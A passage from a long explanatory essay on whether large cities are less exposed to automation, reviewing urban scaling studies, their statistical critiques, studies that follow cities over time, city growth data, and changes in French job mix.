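| Software developers | 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.8% | +0.25 points |
| Primary school teachers | 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.0% | −0.10 points |

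Cashiers widen the difference in automation risk between small and large cities because they are at high risk and more common in small cities. Software developers also widen it because they are at low risk and less common in small cities. Teachers narrow it because they are at low risk and relatively more common in small cities.

In the real data, cashiers contributed more than any other occupation to the difference in automation risk between large and small cities, and developers also widened it. Across all occupations, the low-risk ones contributed most. But when Frank and colleagues added up the contributions by type of job, specialised technical jobs and lower-paid service and clerical jobs explained similar amounts of the difference. Large cities look safer in this comparison partly because they have more engineers and partly because cashiers and clerks make up less of their workforce.

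### Job groups and their exponents

Frank and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups using O*NET, a US government database that rates the importance of 230 skills, forms of knowledge and working conditions to each occupation. They used k-means clustering, which groups items with similar measurements, and then estimated a scaling exponent for each group. Three of the groups appear in the first section's table of exponents, from specialised technical jobs at 1.39 to entertainment and service jobs at 0.94. The other two had exponents close to 1. One was made up largely of technicians, health workers and police, and the other of factory, building and transport workers.

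The labels cover a wide range of jobs. The "entertainment and service" group includes actors, waiters and cashiers, but also bookkeepers, billing clerks, secretaries, bank tellers and data-entry workers. It therefore includes many of the routine cognitive jobs that Eeckhout and colleagues' model predicts firms in expensive cities will automate first. In 2014 bookkeeping clerks had an exponent of 0.96 and general office clerks one of 0.93, so both made up a slightly smaller share of workers in large cities than in small ones. That fits the model, but the same pattern would appear if large cities had never had many clerks.

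The managerial group is just as mixed. Lawyers (1.23) and financial analysts (1.27) are strongly concentrated in large cities, but the group also includes schoolteachers, clergy and customer service staff, whom every town needs. The group's overall exponent of 1.08 therefore understates how concentrated high-paid business services are in large cities.

Exponents for individual rare occupations can be misleading. Statisticians have an exponent of 0.75, which would make them scarcer per worker in large cities, although their occupational group has an exponent of 1.39. A likely reason is that the regression uses logarithms and zero has no logarithm, so cities with no statisticians are left out. The only small cities included are the unusual ones that employ some. Pooling related occupations reduces this problem, so the group exponents are more reliable.

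Broader job categories show the same pattern. In 2015, computer and mathematical jobs in US metropolitan areas had an exponent of about 1.35, while installation, maintenance and repair jobs had one of about 0.97. Across 21 such categories, the exponent tended to be higher where workers had more years of education (correlation 0.62). Among scientific papers, patents and industries, too, fields that need larger teams, newer knowledge or more schooling are more concentrated in large cities. One would expect this from Gomez-Lievano and colleagues' model of complementary inputs, although years of schooling are only a rough stand-in for the number of inputs an activity needs.

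Patent records give some idea of how old the pattern is. The exponent for US patents that combine the newest kinds of technology rose from about 1.15 in 1870 to about 1.55 in the 1930s. It then levelled off, and rose again after the 1970s to almost 1.8 in 2010, while the exponent for the least complex patents fell below 1.2. Computers may have contributed to the recent rise, but most of the earlier rise happened before computers existed. Skilled employment may have become concentrated at different times, because patents don't measure employment and a small number of firms file many of them.

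Frank and colleagues often describe jobs with high exponents as "growing" faster with city size. All their data come from 2014, so "growing" here means only that such jobs are more common in larger cities. The data don't show whether a city will gain these jobs as it grows.

### Specialisation as an explanation

Frank and colleagues proposed that large cities are safer because the division of labour goes further there. Large firms can support specialists and the managers who coordinate them, and average firm size rises with city size. To test the idea they needed a measure of specialisation, and they used normalised Shannon entropy:

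H = −Σ p(j) log p(j) / log n

Here p(j) is the share of a city's workers in occupation j, and n is the number of different occupations in the city. H is 1 if workers are spread evenly across occupations, and it falls towards 0 as they become concentrated in a few. Dividing by log n keeps large cities from looking more diverse just because they have more occupations. Large cities had more occupations but a less even spread of workers across them. A parallel measure based on skills gave the same result.

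They then tried to predict each city's expected impact from automation. Five general characteristics (size, median household income, share of graduates, output per head and number of different occupations) accounted for 53 per cent of the variation. Adding the specialisation of skills raised this to 60 per cent, and adding all three specialisation measures raised it to 66 per cent. To check that the larger model was not just fitting noise, they repeatedly estimated it on a random half of the cities and tested it on the other half. The larger model still explained about ten percentage points more of the variation than the simpler one.

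This does improve prediction, but it is weak evidence that specialisation protects a city. The expected impact comes from the city's job counts and from scores that Frey and Osborne built from O*NET skill ratings. The skill measure uses the same job counts and database, so the two are bound to be related. The estimated effect of city size also changes sign depending on which other variables are in the regression, so the effects of the variables are hard to separate.

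Frank and colleagues warn against treating the regressions as conclusive evidence of causation, which is difficult to identify with data on this scale. They also point out that specialisation can harm a city. Detroit specialised in cars and declined, while the San Francisco Bay Area specialised in information technology and prospered. The effect depends on what a city specialises in, which a general index of specialisation cannot capture.

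### What the scores build in

Frey and Osborne did not observe any automation. They held a workshop at which experts picked out occupations that computers could certainly take over and others that they certainly could not. They then took nine O*NET ratings that they regarded as bottlenecks for computers:

- manual dexterity, finger dexterity and work in cramped or awkward positions
- originality and fine arts
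- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others

A statistical classifier learned how these nine ratings differed between the experts' two lists and used the pattern to give every other occupation a probability of automation. Because of this method, jobs that need a lot of originality or negotiation get low scores. Most of them are professional or managerial jobs, which large cities have more of.

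The imaginary pair of cities from the first section shows how much follows from this. High-skill jobs make up 30 per cent of employment in the large city and 20 per cent in the small one. Suppose that high-skill jobs have a score of 0.2 and all other jobs 0.8. The expected impact is 62 per cent in the large city and 68 per cent in the small one. With only two kinds of job, the difference reduces to

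E_large − E_small = (0.2 − 0.8) × (0.30 − 0.20) = −0.06

Because the larger city has a greater share of high-skill jobs, its impact will be lower as long as those jobs have the lower score. If a different panel of experts gave high-skill jobs 0.6 and other jobs 0.5, the impact would be 53 per cent in the large city and 52 per cent in the small one, reversing the ranking even though no worker had changed jobs. The finding that small cities face a greater impact is therefore largely a restatement of the gap in high-skill job shares, combined with a judgement about which jobs are hard to automate.

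Correlations with other task measures illustrate the overlap. A city's expected impact correlates at 0.83 with the importance of routine manual tasks in its jobs and at −0.79 with that of nonroutine analytic tasks, such as mathematics and programming. Such strong correlations are unsurprising because all the measures describe the same jobs. City size correlates less strongly with the two types of task, at −0.49 and 0.50 respectively. Its correlation with routine cognitive tasks is only −0.14, but that category is not a good measure of clerical work because the ratings behind it include operating machinery and inspecting equipment.

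Frank and colleagues tested whether errors in the scores could have produced their result. They added a random error to every occupation's score, recalculated each city's impact, and repeated this 500 times for each size of error. Even with errors of up to 0.5 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, larger cities still had lower impacts. They also removed occupations at random and found no trial with the opposite trend until they had removed half of the occupations.

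These checks deal with independent mistakes. Excessive pessimism about one occupation and excessive optimism about another largely cancel in an average over hundreds of jobs. An error that affects all analytic jobs in the same direction remains in the average. This kind of error is most likely when a new technology turns out to be good at something experts thought was hard.

### How the forecasts have fared

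Frey and Osborne first circulated their scores in 2013 and suggested a horizon of perhaps one or two decades, part of which has now passed. Computers have not eliminated anything close to 47 per cent of US jobs. This counts against reading the figure as a forecast of job losses, as many did. It does not strictly refute the scores, which concern what machines could do and not what firms would find worth buying.

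The scores were better at predicting the direction of change. Deming and colleagues found a recent US shift towards high-paid jobs, which is roughly what the scores would have predicted. Assuming that earlier trends would continue would have given the same prediction.

The list of bottlenecks is now the most outdated part of these comparisons. Generative AI systems can write, illustrate, argue and program, so originality, fine arts and persuasion no longer identify work that computers cannot attempt. Software developers helped to make large cities look safe in 2014, but these systems are well suited to their work, and large cities tend to rank as more exposed on newer scores. Machines still struggle with dexterity and work in awkward positions, which favours some manual jobs that are common in small cities.

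A better test of the city forecasts would compare each city's 2014 figure with the jobs it later lost or changed. That was impossible in 2018, and Frank and colleagues accepted that their percentages could be validated only with time. They expected the ranking of cities to be more reliable than the percentages themselves, but for generative AI, at least, the ranking is most in doubt.

### The same exercise in China

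If large cities have more skilled work because of size itself, other countries should show a similar pattern. *Automation Impacts on China's Polarized Job Market* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) repeated the US study's calculation for 102 Chinese cities with data from the 2010 census. Three of its authors also co-wrote the US study. They and their colleagues matched 413 Chinese occupations to US ones by title and description and gave them Frey and Osborne's scores.

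The average expected impact of automation was 79 per cent, well above the US level, because so many people worked in farming and manufacturing. The impact was not related to city size overall (p = 0.86). It was 64 per cent in Beijing and 67 per cent in Shanghai, but 83 per cent in Nanyang, another very large city. In Sanya, a small tourist city, it was 71 per cent.

Chen and colleagues divided the cities by how much the central government had favoured them, measured by their number of state-backed elite universities and daily high-speed trains. This gave 20 "premium" cities and 82 others. Larger cities had lower expected impacts within the premium group, with a steeper slope than in the United States, but higher expected impacts among the rest. The two slopes cancelled out in the full sample. Dividing the cities by administrative rank gave the same result.

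Chen and colleagues attribute the split to planning. In their account, the state put its universities and transport links into a few centres of innovation, finance and services, while other cities specialised in farming, mining or manufacturing. In those other cities, jobs in farming, production and construction scaled superlinearly with size. Chen and colleagues say they lacked the historical documents needed to confirm the role of planning. Skilled work may also partly determine which group a city falls into, since a government may give universities and railways to cities that already have many skilled workers.

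Chinese city boundaries also complicate the comparison. In Nanyang, 79 per cent of workers were in farming and other primary industries, which suggests that the "city" takes in a large rural area. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn, 2013) lists Chinese prefecture-level cities among the administrative units that are not really cities. If large prefectures contain more villages, the way boundaries are drawn may partly explain why the data show no relationship between size and skill. The sample also covers only about a third of China's cities, those whose governments had published the census tables.

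The Chinese results weaken any claim that city size alone brings skilled work. Altmann distinguishes the observation that some city totals scale nonlinearly with population from a stronger theory that the same exponents apply to a whole class of quantities. The US data on jobs support the observation for one country. The Chinese data suggest that where a government puts its universities, railways and officials can override the effect of size, or perhaps create what looks like an effect of size.

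### Industry mix and the fit of the curve

Statisticians have raised more basic doubts about scaling exponents. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011) reanalysed one of the best-known examples of superlinear scaling, the economic output of 366 US metropolitan areas in 2006. The exponent was 1.12, as others had found. Population accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in total output but only 24 per cent of the variation in output per head.

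Both figures describe the same curve. Total output Y is output per head y multiplied by population N, so

ln Y = ln y + ln N

Total output (Y) is population (N) multiplied by output per head, so a regression of ln Y on ln N has population on both sides. Cities differ so much in population that, by Shalizi's calculation, it would account for 94 per cent of the variation in total output even if output per head had nothing to do with city size. Predicting a city's output per head from its population gave an error of about 26 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent from guessing the same figure for every city.

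Other curves fitted as well as the power law, including one in which output per head eventually stops rising. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn replied that these curves fit well but no better than the power law, and stressed that scaling describes an average from which individual cities will deviate. Over the range of sizes that real cities cover, a power law with an exponent near 1 is hard to distinguish from a logarithmic curve. The two sides are therefore not far apart, since both accept that the data allow a power law but do not single it out. The choice of curve matters for extrapolating to a city of 50 million, but matters less for the gap claim, which requires only that the skilled share be higher in larger cities.

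The inflated fit for city totals is not a serious problem for Frank and colleagues' main result either, because expected impact is an average per worker. The R² between city size and expected impact is 0.28, close to what Shalizi found for output per head. This is a fairer measure of how much size can predict than the R² for a city total.

Shalizi also argued that a city's mix of industries may explain the relationship between its size and its output per head. Geographers have long described a hierarchy of central places, in which the most specialised services locate where they can reach the most customers. Most towns can support a family doctor, fewer can support a surgeon, and fewer still a professor of surgery. Shalizi added to the regression the shares of a city's output that came from information and communications technology, finance, professional and technical services, and company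 management. In the 133 cities with full data, population then had practically no remaining effect on output per head (exponent −0.003, standard error 0.028), and the model predicted output per head better than size alone did.

Shalizi's result suggests that a city's size adds little to an explanation of its output once its industries are known. But the four industries employ many professionals and managers, so holding them constant also removes much of the difference in job mix between large and small cities. The result therefore supports the claim that there is a gap in skilled jobs between these cities, while casting doubt on population as its cause. Shalizi argues that if a town's population suddenly doubled, there would be no reason to expect it to acquire the industries of a city twice its size, since in a hierarchy of cities New York's large number of bankers depends on smaller cities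 such as Peoria having few.

### City boundaries

An exponent also depends on how city boundaries are drawn. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) report in *Is this scaling nonlinear?* that the exponent for carbon dioxide emissions is above or below 1 depending on whether researchers use municipal borders or metropolitan areas. They also describe work by Arcaute and colleagues (2015), who tried many ways of drawing city boundaries and found that the evidence for exponents other than 1 almost disappeared. *Tomography of scaling* (2019) concludes from such results that when an exponent fluctuates with the definition of a city, it is simpler to suppose that the true relationship is linear.

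Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn had already described the opposite case, in which badly drawn boundaries can hide a real effect. If the true exponent is 1.39 and specialised jobs make up 1 per cent of employment in a city of 100,000 workers, they should make up about 2.5 per cent in a city of a million. If a statistical office combines ten separate cities of 100,000 workers into a single region, that region also has a million workers, but specialised jobs are still only 1 per cent of the total, because joining the cities on paper does not create one labour market. Comparing such regions with small cities would give an exponent of 1.

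Splitting a real city can also distort the results, for example if it separates a business district from the suburbs where its workers live. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn show that wrongly merging places pulls exponents towards 1, whereas splitting a city can push them in either direction. They explain how a true effect could disappear from the estimates, but do not show that one exists in any given country. A finding of β = 1 under many definitions might mean that size has no effect or that most of the definitions are poor.

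This criticism applies less to the US job data than to most, because commuting determines the boundaries of US metropolitan areas. Other reasonable boundaries could still change the exponent for specialised jobs, and testing them would be more useful than repeating the tests that add random error to the automation scores.

### Scatter and the choice of statistical model

Leitão and colleagues asked how strong the evidence against β = 1 is after properly accounting for the scatter of cities around the curve. The usual least-squares regression on logarithms assumes the same proportional scatter for small and large cities and gives every city equal weight. Neither choice is obviously right, since small cities usually vary more and most of the population may live in a few large ones.

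Leitão and colleagues compared five models on 15 datasets. Four of the models treat each city as one observation and make different assumptions about the scatter. The fifth assigns items such as patents or dollars to individual people, with a probability proportional to N^(β−1), where N is the population of the person's city. Large cities count for more in this model because more people live in them. For each model, Leitão and colleagues then tested whether letting β vary improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

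The answers often depended on the model. Income in British cities looked linear under three models and superlinear under two. For the output of Brazilian municipalities, the models gave estimated exponents from 1.04 to 2.00 from the same data. US output was among the more stable cases, with superlinear scaling under all five models and exponents between 1.11 and 1.14. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) applies the same kind of test alongside the usual method and reports superlinear scaling in England and Wales, so the British evidence remains in dispute.

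Frank and colleagues ran all five models on their job groups. The table gives the ordinary least-squares estimate and the range of estimates from the other four.

| Job group | Least squares | Other four models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised technical | 1.38 | 1.13 to 1.29 |
| Managerial and professional | 1.08 | 1.06 to 1.07 |
| Technicians, health workers, police | 1.02 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Factory, building and transport | 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
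| Entertainment, service and clerical | 0.94 | 0.95 to 0.97 |

Specialised jobs scaled superlinearly with city size under every model, and more steeply than the other groups. This result held when Frank and colleagues sorted the occupations into any number of groups from three to seven, and it generally held when they repeated the sorting on random subsets of occupations.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. An exponent of 1.38 implies that the share of specialised jobs is 140 per cent higher in a city ten times as large, while 1.13, the estimate from the model that gives large cities the most weight, implies that it is only 35 per cent higher. Both figures support the claim that larger cities in the United States had a higher share of specialised jobs in 2014. But a researcher who later finds that the exponent has risen from, say, 1.2 to 1.3 will need to show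 that the change is not due to a different statistical model.

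## Studies that follow cities as they grow

Frank and colleagues estimated their exponents by comparing different US cities in a single year, so the exponents cannot show whether a city gains specialised jobs as it grows. Bettencourt and colleagues assume in their growth equation that a single city follows, over time, an exponent found by comparing different cities. Researchers have tested that assumption with many years of data and disagree about the result.

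### Three cities and a misleading line

Suppose a country has three cities, and each grows by a fifth over 20 years.

| City | Residents, 2000 | Specialised jobs, 2000 | Residents, 2020 | Specialised jobs, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100,000 | 1,000 | 120,000 | 1,200 |
| Medium | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,200,000 | 24,000 |
| Large | 10,000,000 | 400,000 | 12,000,000 | 480,000 |

On logarithmic axes, the line through the three cities has a slope of 1.30 in both years. But specialised jobs and residents both rose by 20 per cent in every city, so each city's own path has a slope of 1. If the small city grew tenfold, the line would predict 20,000 specialised jobs, but the city would have only 10,000 if it stayed on its own path.

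The slope of 1.30 reflects whatever made the cities different to begin with. For example, a large city might be a capital with ministries and an old university, and a small one might be a former mill town.

A city's path can also be steeper than the line. Suppose cheaper software raises the number of specialised jobs by 30 per cent in every city. If one city's population also grows by 5 per cent and it adds specialised jobs in proportion, its specialised jobs rise by 36.5 per cent. Its own exponent is then ln 1.365 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 6.4. Almost all of that comes from a national change that happened as the city grew. Much of the dispute is about how to separate such changes from the effect of size.

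### The case for a common path

*The universal pathway to innovative urban economies* (Hong, Frank and colleagues, 2020) argues that US cities pass through similar mixes of industries as they grow. It uses yearly job counts for 19 broad industries in 350 metropolitan areas from 1998 to 2013. Industry indicates skill less precisely than occupation does, since a law firm employs receptionists as well as lawyers.

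The researchers divided each industry's share of a city's jobs by its share of jobs in all the cities combined. If finance provides 6 per cent of jobs in one city and 4 per cent overall, the ratio is 1.5. They called an industry characteristic of a city if its ratio was above 1. The characteristic industries of small cities, such as farming and mining, tended to have exponents below 1, while those of large cities, such as company management and professional services, tended to have exponents above 1. The shift came at a population of about 1.2 million, roughly that of Louisville, Kentucky.

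Hong and colleagues also derived this threshold mathematically. They combined the scaling formula with Zipf's law, under which the number of cities of size N falls in proportion to 1/N². The ratio for an industry with exponent β is then

ratio = (β − 1) ln(N_max/N_min) N^(β−1) / (N_max^(β−1) − N_min^(β−1))

where N_max and N_min are the populations of the largest and smallest cities. For exponents close to 1, the ratio passes through 1 when N = √(N_max × N_min). A range from 60,000 people to 20 million puts the threshold at 1.1 million, close to the published figure. If the data also included towns of 10,000, the threshold would fall to about 450,000, although no city's economy had changed. The figure of 1.2 million is therefore the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, and a city need not change abruptly on reaching it. The job counts do show that the 50 or so largest cities resemble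 one another, but a gradual change with size could produce the same pattern.

To study change over time, Hong and colleagues sorted the cities by size into 20 groups and gave each group a profile of its average ratios for the 19 industries. They then correlated one group's profile in a given year with another group's profile in later years. Their lead-follow measure is the change in this correlation over a decade. Over ten years, smaller cities became about 3 per cent more similar to what larger cities had been, while larger cities became 4 per cent less similar to what smaller cities had been.

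Large cities therefore seem to change first and small ones to follow. But the measure groups cities by size, not growth, so a small city can follow without gaining residents. The gap also may not close, because a small city can approach a large city's old profile while the large city moves further ahead.

Their other measure, the recapitulation score, deals with growth directly. For each industry, they compared changes in jobs with changes in population across the 350 cities:

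Δ log Y = T + β̂ Δ log N

Here Δ means the change from 1998 to 2013, and T is the national trend in that industry. The coefficient β̂ is the percentage by which jobs rose for each extra one per cent of population growth. The score is

S = 1 − |β̂ − β| / β

so an industry scores 1 if its coefficient over time equals its exponent across cities. The average score was about 0.7, which Hong and colleagues regard as high.

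| Industry | Across cities (β) | Over time (β̂) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| Company management | 1.46 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Manufacturing | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.22 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Information | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Finance and insurance | 1.17 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.7 is weaker evidence than it appears, because cities can score higher even when none of them follows the line. If the three imaginary cities grow at different rates but each still adds specialised jobs in proportion to its residents, β̂ is exactly 1 and the score is 1 − 0.30/1.30 = 0.77.

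Twelve of the 19 industries have exponents above 1 across cities, but only two of them, education and company management, also have coefficients above 1 over time. If one city's population grew by 10 per cent more than another's, its professional services jobs grew by about 8 per cent more, compared with the 12 per cent implied by the exponent across cities. Most other industries also had less extra job growth than extra population growth. The coefficient for professional services is the median of the 19, so a city's faster growth probably made little difference to their share of its jobs.

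Hong and colleagues found that industries with local customers, such as education and retail, follow the common path most closely. Industries that sell to other places, such as finance, tend to follow it less, and Hong and colleagues accept that most innovative industries are unlikely to follow it. The evidence for a common path is therefore weakest for several of the industries that matter most to the gap in skilled work. The study also does not claim that growth causes the changes.

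### Brazilian cities and the national trend

In *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities*, Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2020) merged adjoining municipalities in Brazil into 5,507 cities and tracked their economic output and the length of their water networks from 1998 to 2014. Across cities, the exponent for output averaged 1.04. Exponents for individual cities varied widely, and most were much higher.

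National growth explains much of the difference. If the exponent across cities (β) is stable, the exponent for city i is

β_i = β + F / ln b_i

where b_i is the city's final population divided by its initial population, and F is the logarithm of the growth in output common to all cities. Suppose this common growth is 50 per cent. A city whose population grows by 5 per cent will then have an exponent of about 9.4, and one that doubles will have an exponent of about 1.6. The slow-growing city has the higher exponent because the formula divides the same national boom by a smaller amount of population growth.

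When Ribeiro and colleagues subtracted the national trend, the exponents for output clustered around the value found across cities. They set out three conditions for such a match:

- The calculation must exclude influences from outside the city, such as national growth.
- The exponent across cities must stay constant.
- The city's population must grow enough.

The water network did not meet the second condition. Its cross-city exponent fell during the period, and removing the national trend made the match worse. The third condition excludes most cities. Average exponents moved closer to the cross-city exponent as the researchers raised the minimum growth rate, but only 13 cities passed the strictest threshold.

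The match for output also comes partly from the method. A fitted line passes through or close to the average city in every year. If the slope stays constant and a researcher subtracts the line's upward or downward shift, the average city has to move along the line. In the three-city example, the line keeps its slope of 1.30 but shifts down by about 5 per cent between 2000 and 2020. Correcting for that shift raises each city's exponent from 1 to 1.30, even though jobs grew only at the same rate as the population.

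Hong and colleagues avoid this problem because they estimate the national trend by comparing cities that grew at different rates. Their test is therefore stricter, and it supports a common path for skilled industries less strongly than their average score suggests.

### Growth that the line does not predict

In *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of exponent without removing national trends. They used data on 275 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2016 and on traffic delays in 101 US cities from 1982 to 2014.

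| Quantity | Exponent across cities | Average exponent within cities over time |
|---|---|---|
| Built-up area, China | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Road length, China | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Economic output, China | 1.14 | 3.18 |
| Traffic delay, United States | 1.29 | 2.41 |

Larger Chinese cities used less built-up land per resident than smaller ones (an exponent below 1), but in nearly 60 per cent of cities, built-up land grew faster than population (an exponent above 1). The share of cities with an exponent above 1 also changed over time, from 38 per cent between 2000 and 2008 to 64 per cent between 2008 and 2016. A planner who used the comparison between cities to predict how much land a growing city would need would usually have predicted too little.

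The figure of 3.18 for output is less informative, because China's boom raised output in cities of every size. Hong, Frank and colleagues had already made this point about research on US congestion in *A common trajectory recapitulated by urban economies* (2018), an early version of their study. They argued that measuring the effect of size properly requires removing the national trend.

Xu and colleagues also proposed a way to connect the two kinds of exponent. They split a city's growth into supposed growth, which is the amount that the line across cities predicts from its population growth, and extra growth, which is the remainder. For example, if one city is ten times as large as another, the exponent for specialised jobs is 1.30, and both populations grow by 10 per cent, the supposed growth in specialised jobs is about 13 per cent in each city. If these jobs instead rise by 20 per cent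 in the small city and 32 per cent in the large one, the large city has more extra growth, and the exponent rises to 1.34.

This can test the widening claim without assuming that cities follow a common path. If automation widened the gap as a ratio, it must have raised the growth rate of skilled jobs more in large cities than in small ones. The direction of change can reverse within a few years. For Chinese output, the exponent rose from 2000 to 2009 and then fell. Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to an economic shift towards inland China, which favoured small and medium-sized cities.

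### What the exponent across cities measures

Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, worked out how individual paths combine to produce the exponent across cities. Near any given date, they describe the path of city i as

ln Y_i = α_i + β_i ln N_i

where β_i is the slope of the city's own path and α_i is its level. Writing x for ln N, they show that the exponent across cities is

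β = ⟨β_i⟩ + Cov(x, α)/Var(x) + Cov(x, (β_i − ⟨β_i⟩)x)/Var(x)

Angle brackets mean an average over cities, Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high in the same cities. The expression adds the average slope of the cities' own paths, a term for larger cities having higher levels, and a term for slopes that vary with size. For the three imaginary cities, the sum is 1 + 0.30 + 0 = 1.30, so the excess over 1 comes entirely from the larger cities' higher levels.

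Marquis and Barthelemy then applied the formula to real data. As each of 19 cities grew, its built-up area increased roughly in proportion to its population, though in some cases density changed along the way. But comparing the same cities with one another gave an exponent of only 0.5 to 0.7. For total wages in 363 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015, the exponent across cities stayed close to 1.13, while the average exponent within cities was usually 4 to 5. Traffic delays in 101 US cities also had a stable exponent across cities, but individual cities followed very different paths. Marquis and Barthelemy conclude that planners should not use exponents from comparisons between cities to predict how a particular city will grow.

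That conclusion is sound, but the wage figures overstate the conflict because they include the national rise in pay. If a city grows by 1 per cent a year while pay per resident rises by 3.5 per cent everywhere, its total wages rise by about 4.5 per cent. Its exponent is then about 4.5 even if city size has no effect on pay. The two exponents nearly matched only once, just after the 2008 financial crisis, which would be expected if weak pay growth had temporarily removed most of the national trend.

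Marquis and Barthelemy object to removing the trend, the method Hong and colleagues use, because any agreement then depends on a correction for the whole system of cities. This objection applies more strongly to the Brazilian study, where the correction produces much of the agreement. The results for built-up area are harder to dismiss, though 19 cities is a small sample.

If researchers studying automation leave the national trend in the data, they may attribute changes that happened in every city to one city's growth. If they remove the trend, they also remove any effect that automation had on all cities equally. They therefore cannot use an exponent for a city's path to measure the effect of automation unless they also know how much each city automated.

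### Population growth by city size

The growth claim is about which cities grow. The best international evidence on it comes from Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2025), in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*. They combined satellite images with census data to estimate city populations from 1975 to 2025 in 99 countries that contain 94 per cent of the world's people. For the United States, they also used census records going back to 1850. They define a city as a continuous built-up or densely populated area with at least 5,000 people.

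Their main measure is a slope, b, that relates a city's growth over ten years to its initial size:

N(t + 10)/N(t) ∝ N(t)^b

If the slope b is 0, large and small cities grow at the same percentage rate on average. If b is 0.03, a city ten times as large as another ends the decade about 7 per cent further ahead of it than it started, because 10^0.03 ≈ 1.07. In the median country, b was about 0.012, so the larger city gained about 3 per cent on the smaller one per decade. Slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.1 across countries.

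Cities of more than a million people outgrew the national average by about 7 per cent in Asia and Africa, and by a modest amount in Europe. In the Americas, they grew 1.6 per cent less than average, and medium-sized cities grew the most. These percentages compare growth factors, so if a country's cities grew from 100 to 120 on average, an advantage of 7 per cent means that its largest cities grew from 100 to about 128.

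The level of urbanisation explains much of the difference between regions. In less urbanised countries, cities of more than a million grew 7.3 per cent faster than the national average, but in more urbanised countries they only matched it. Within countries over time, b also tends to fall by about 0.01 when the urban share of the population rises by 20 percentage points. Large cities in South Korea and the United States had a strong advantage early on and later lost most of it. Still, urbanisation accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in b, so countries at the same stage can differ considerably.

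The definition of a city affects these results. A satellite town whose residents commute to a large city may count as a separate place, so the large city's figures miss any growth that spills over into the town. When Musso and colleagues defined cities by commuting area, the advantage of large cities was typically greater, but it still declined with urbanisation.

They found that suburban growth explained only part of the decline, and they did not identify the other causes. Possible causes include slower migration from the countryside, higher housing costs, congestion, and the spread of economic activity to smaller places.

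### Remote work after 2020

Remote work could weaken large cities' growth further. After 2020, it allowed some people to leave large cities and keep their jobs there, much as the models of cheap communication predict. Many employers later asked staff to come in for part of the week, which again limits how far away they can live. Musso and colleagues measure growth over ten-year intervals, which are too long to separate the initial departures from any later return.

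Remote work also makes it harder to say where a skilled job is. Suppose a city has a million residents and 20,000 specialised workers, and 5,000 of those workers move away with 5,000 relatives but keep their jobs. The ratio of specialised jobs to residents rises from 2.00 to 2.02 per cent if employers report the jobs at their city offices, but falls to about 1.5 per cent if a survey counts workers where they live. Depending on which data they use, researchers could report a wider or a narrower gap between cities even though no firm has hired or dismissed anyone.

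Video calls only change where engineers work, so these moves would not show that automation shrinks large cities. However, a city's population figures alone, like IT budgets, cannot separate the effects of video calls from those of automation.

### What the growth record leaves of the claim

Between 1975 and 2025, as computers spread through offices and factories, the largest cities in more urbanised countries grew no faster than average. Large cities had their clearest growth advantage in less urbanised countries, which generally had less automation and more people still moving in from the countryside. This international pattern does not fit the simplest form of the growth claim, which predicts that large cities will outgrow small ones where automation is most advanced.

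The record is also consistent with a smaller effect. If automation added 3 per cent per decade to the population of large cities and rising rents pushed out about the same number of people, those cities would grow at the average rate, but without automation they would have grown more slowly than average. The US census series is also not enough to establish timing, because its sources cover 1850 to 1940 and 1990 to 2020 and leave out the decades when computers first came into use.

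Cities can grow at the same rate and still become less alike. The job mixes of large and small French cities diverged without a matching difference in population growth. Skilled people moving between cities can cause this even if city populations stay level. A direct test of the growth claim has to compare cities that automated to different degrees, as some researchers have tried to do for US cities after computers arrived.

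## Changes in cities' job mix since 1970

Job records for France, the United States, Germany and Britain go back several decades. Researchers can use them to test the widening claim and to see whether large cities gained mainly skilled jobs, or gained both skilled and low-paid jobs while losing middle-paid ones.

### French cities, 1994 to 2015

French companies must report every job to the state each year, with its pay, hours and location. Davis and colleagues used these reports to follow 117 metropolitan areas with more than 50,000 people. They ranked 18 occupations by average pay in 1994 and divided them into three groups: high-paid, such as managers and engineers; middle-paid, such as office and factory workers; and low-paid, such as sales and personal service workers. The figures leave out the public sector and most self-employed craftspeople.

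The table gives each group's share of hours worked in 1994 and 2015.

| City size | High-paid | Middle-paid | Low-paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 23% → 37% | 65% → 45% | 12% → 18% |
| Other cities above 750,000 | 14% → 25% | 74% → 57% | 12% → 18% |
| 200,000 to 500,000 | 10% → 16% | 77% → 64% | 13% → 20% |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 8% → 12% | 79% → 67% | 13% → 21% |

The share of middle-paid jobs fell by 20 percentage points in Paris and by 12 in the smallest cities, although Paris started with a smaller share. About two thirds of the jobs that replaced them in Paris were high-paid and one third low-paid, while in the smallest cities about one third were high-paid and two thirds low-paid. The shares of high-paid and low-paid jobs both rose in 115 of the 117 cities.

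Paris's lead over the smallest cities in the share of high-paid work widened from 15 percentage points in 1994 to 25 in 2015. The change in relative terms is less clear. The high-paid share grew by 57 per cent in Paris and by 49 per cent in the smallest cities, but it grew by 61 to 77 per cent in every group in between, so the ratio of Paris's share to theirs fell. The ratio rose most between the large provincial cities and the smallest ones.

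Education levels changed in a similar way. Between 1990 and 2015, the share of graduates among working-age people rose by 10.5 points in the average city. For every 10 points by which one city's share exceeded another's in 1990, its share rose by about 7.6 points more over the period.

City populations grew by 9.9 per cent on average, with no significant difference between large and small cities.

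### Middle-paid jobs near the top of the range

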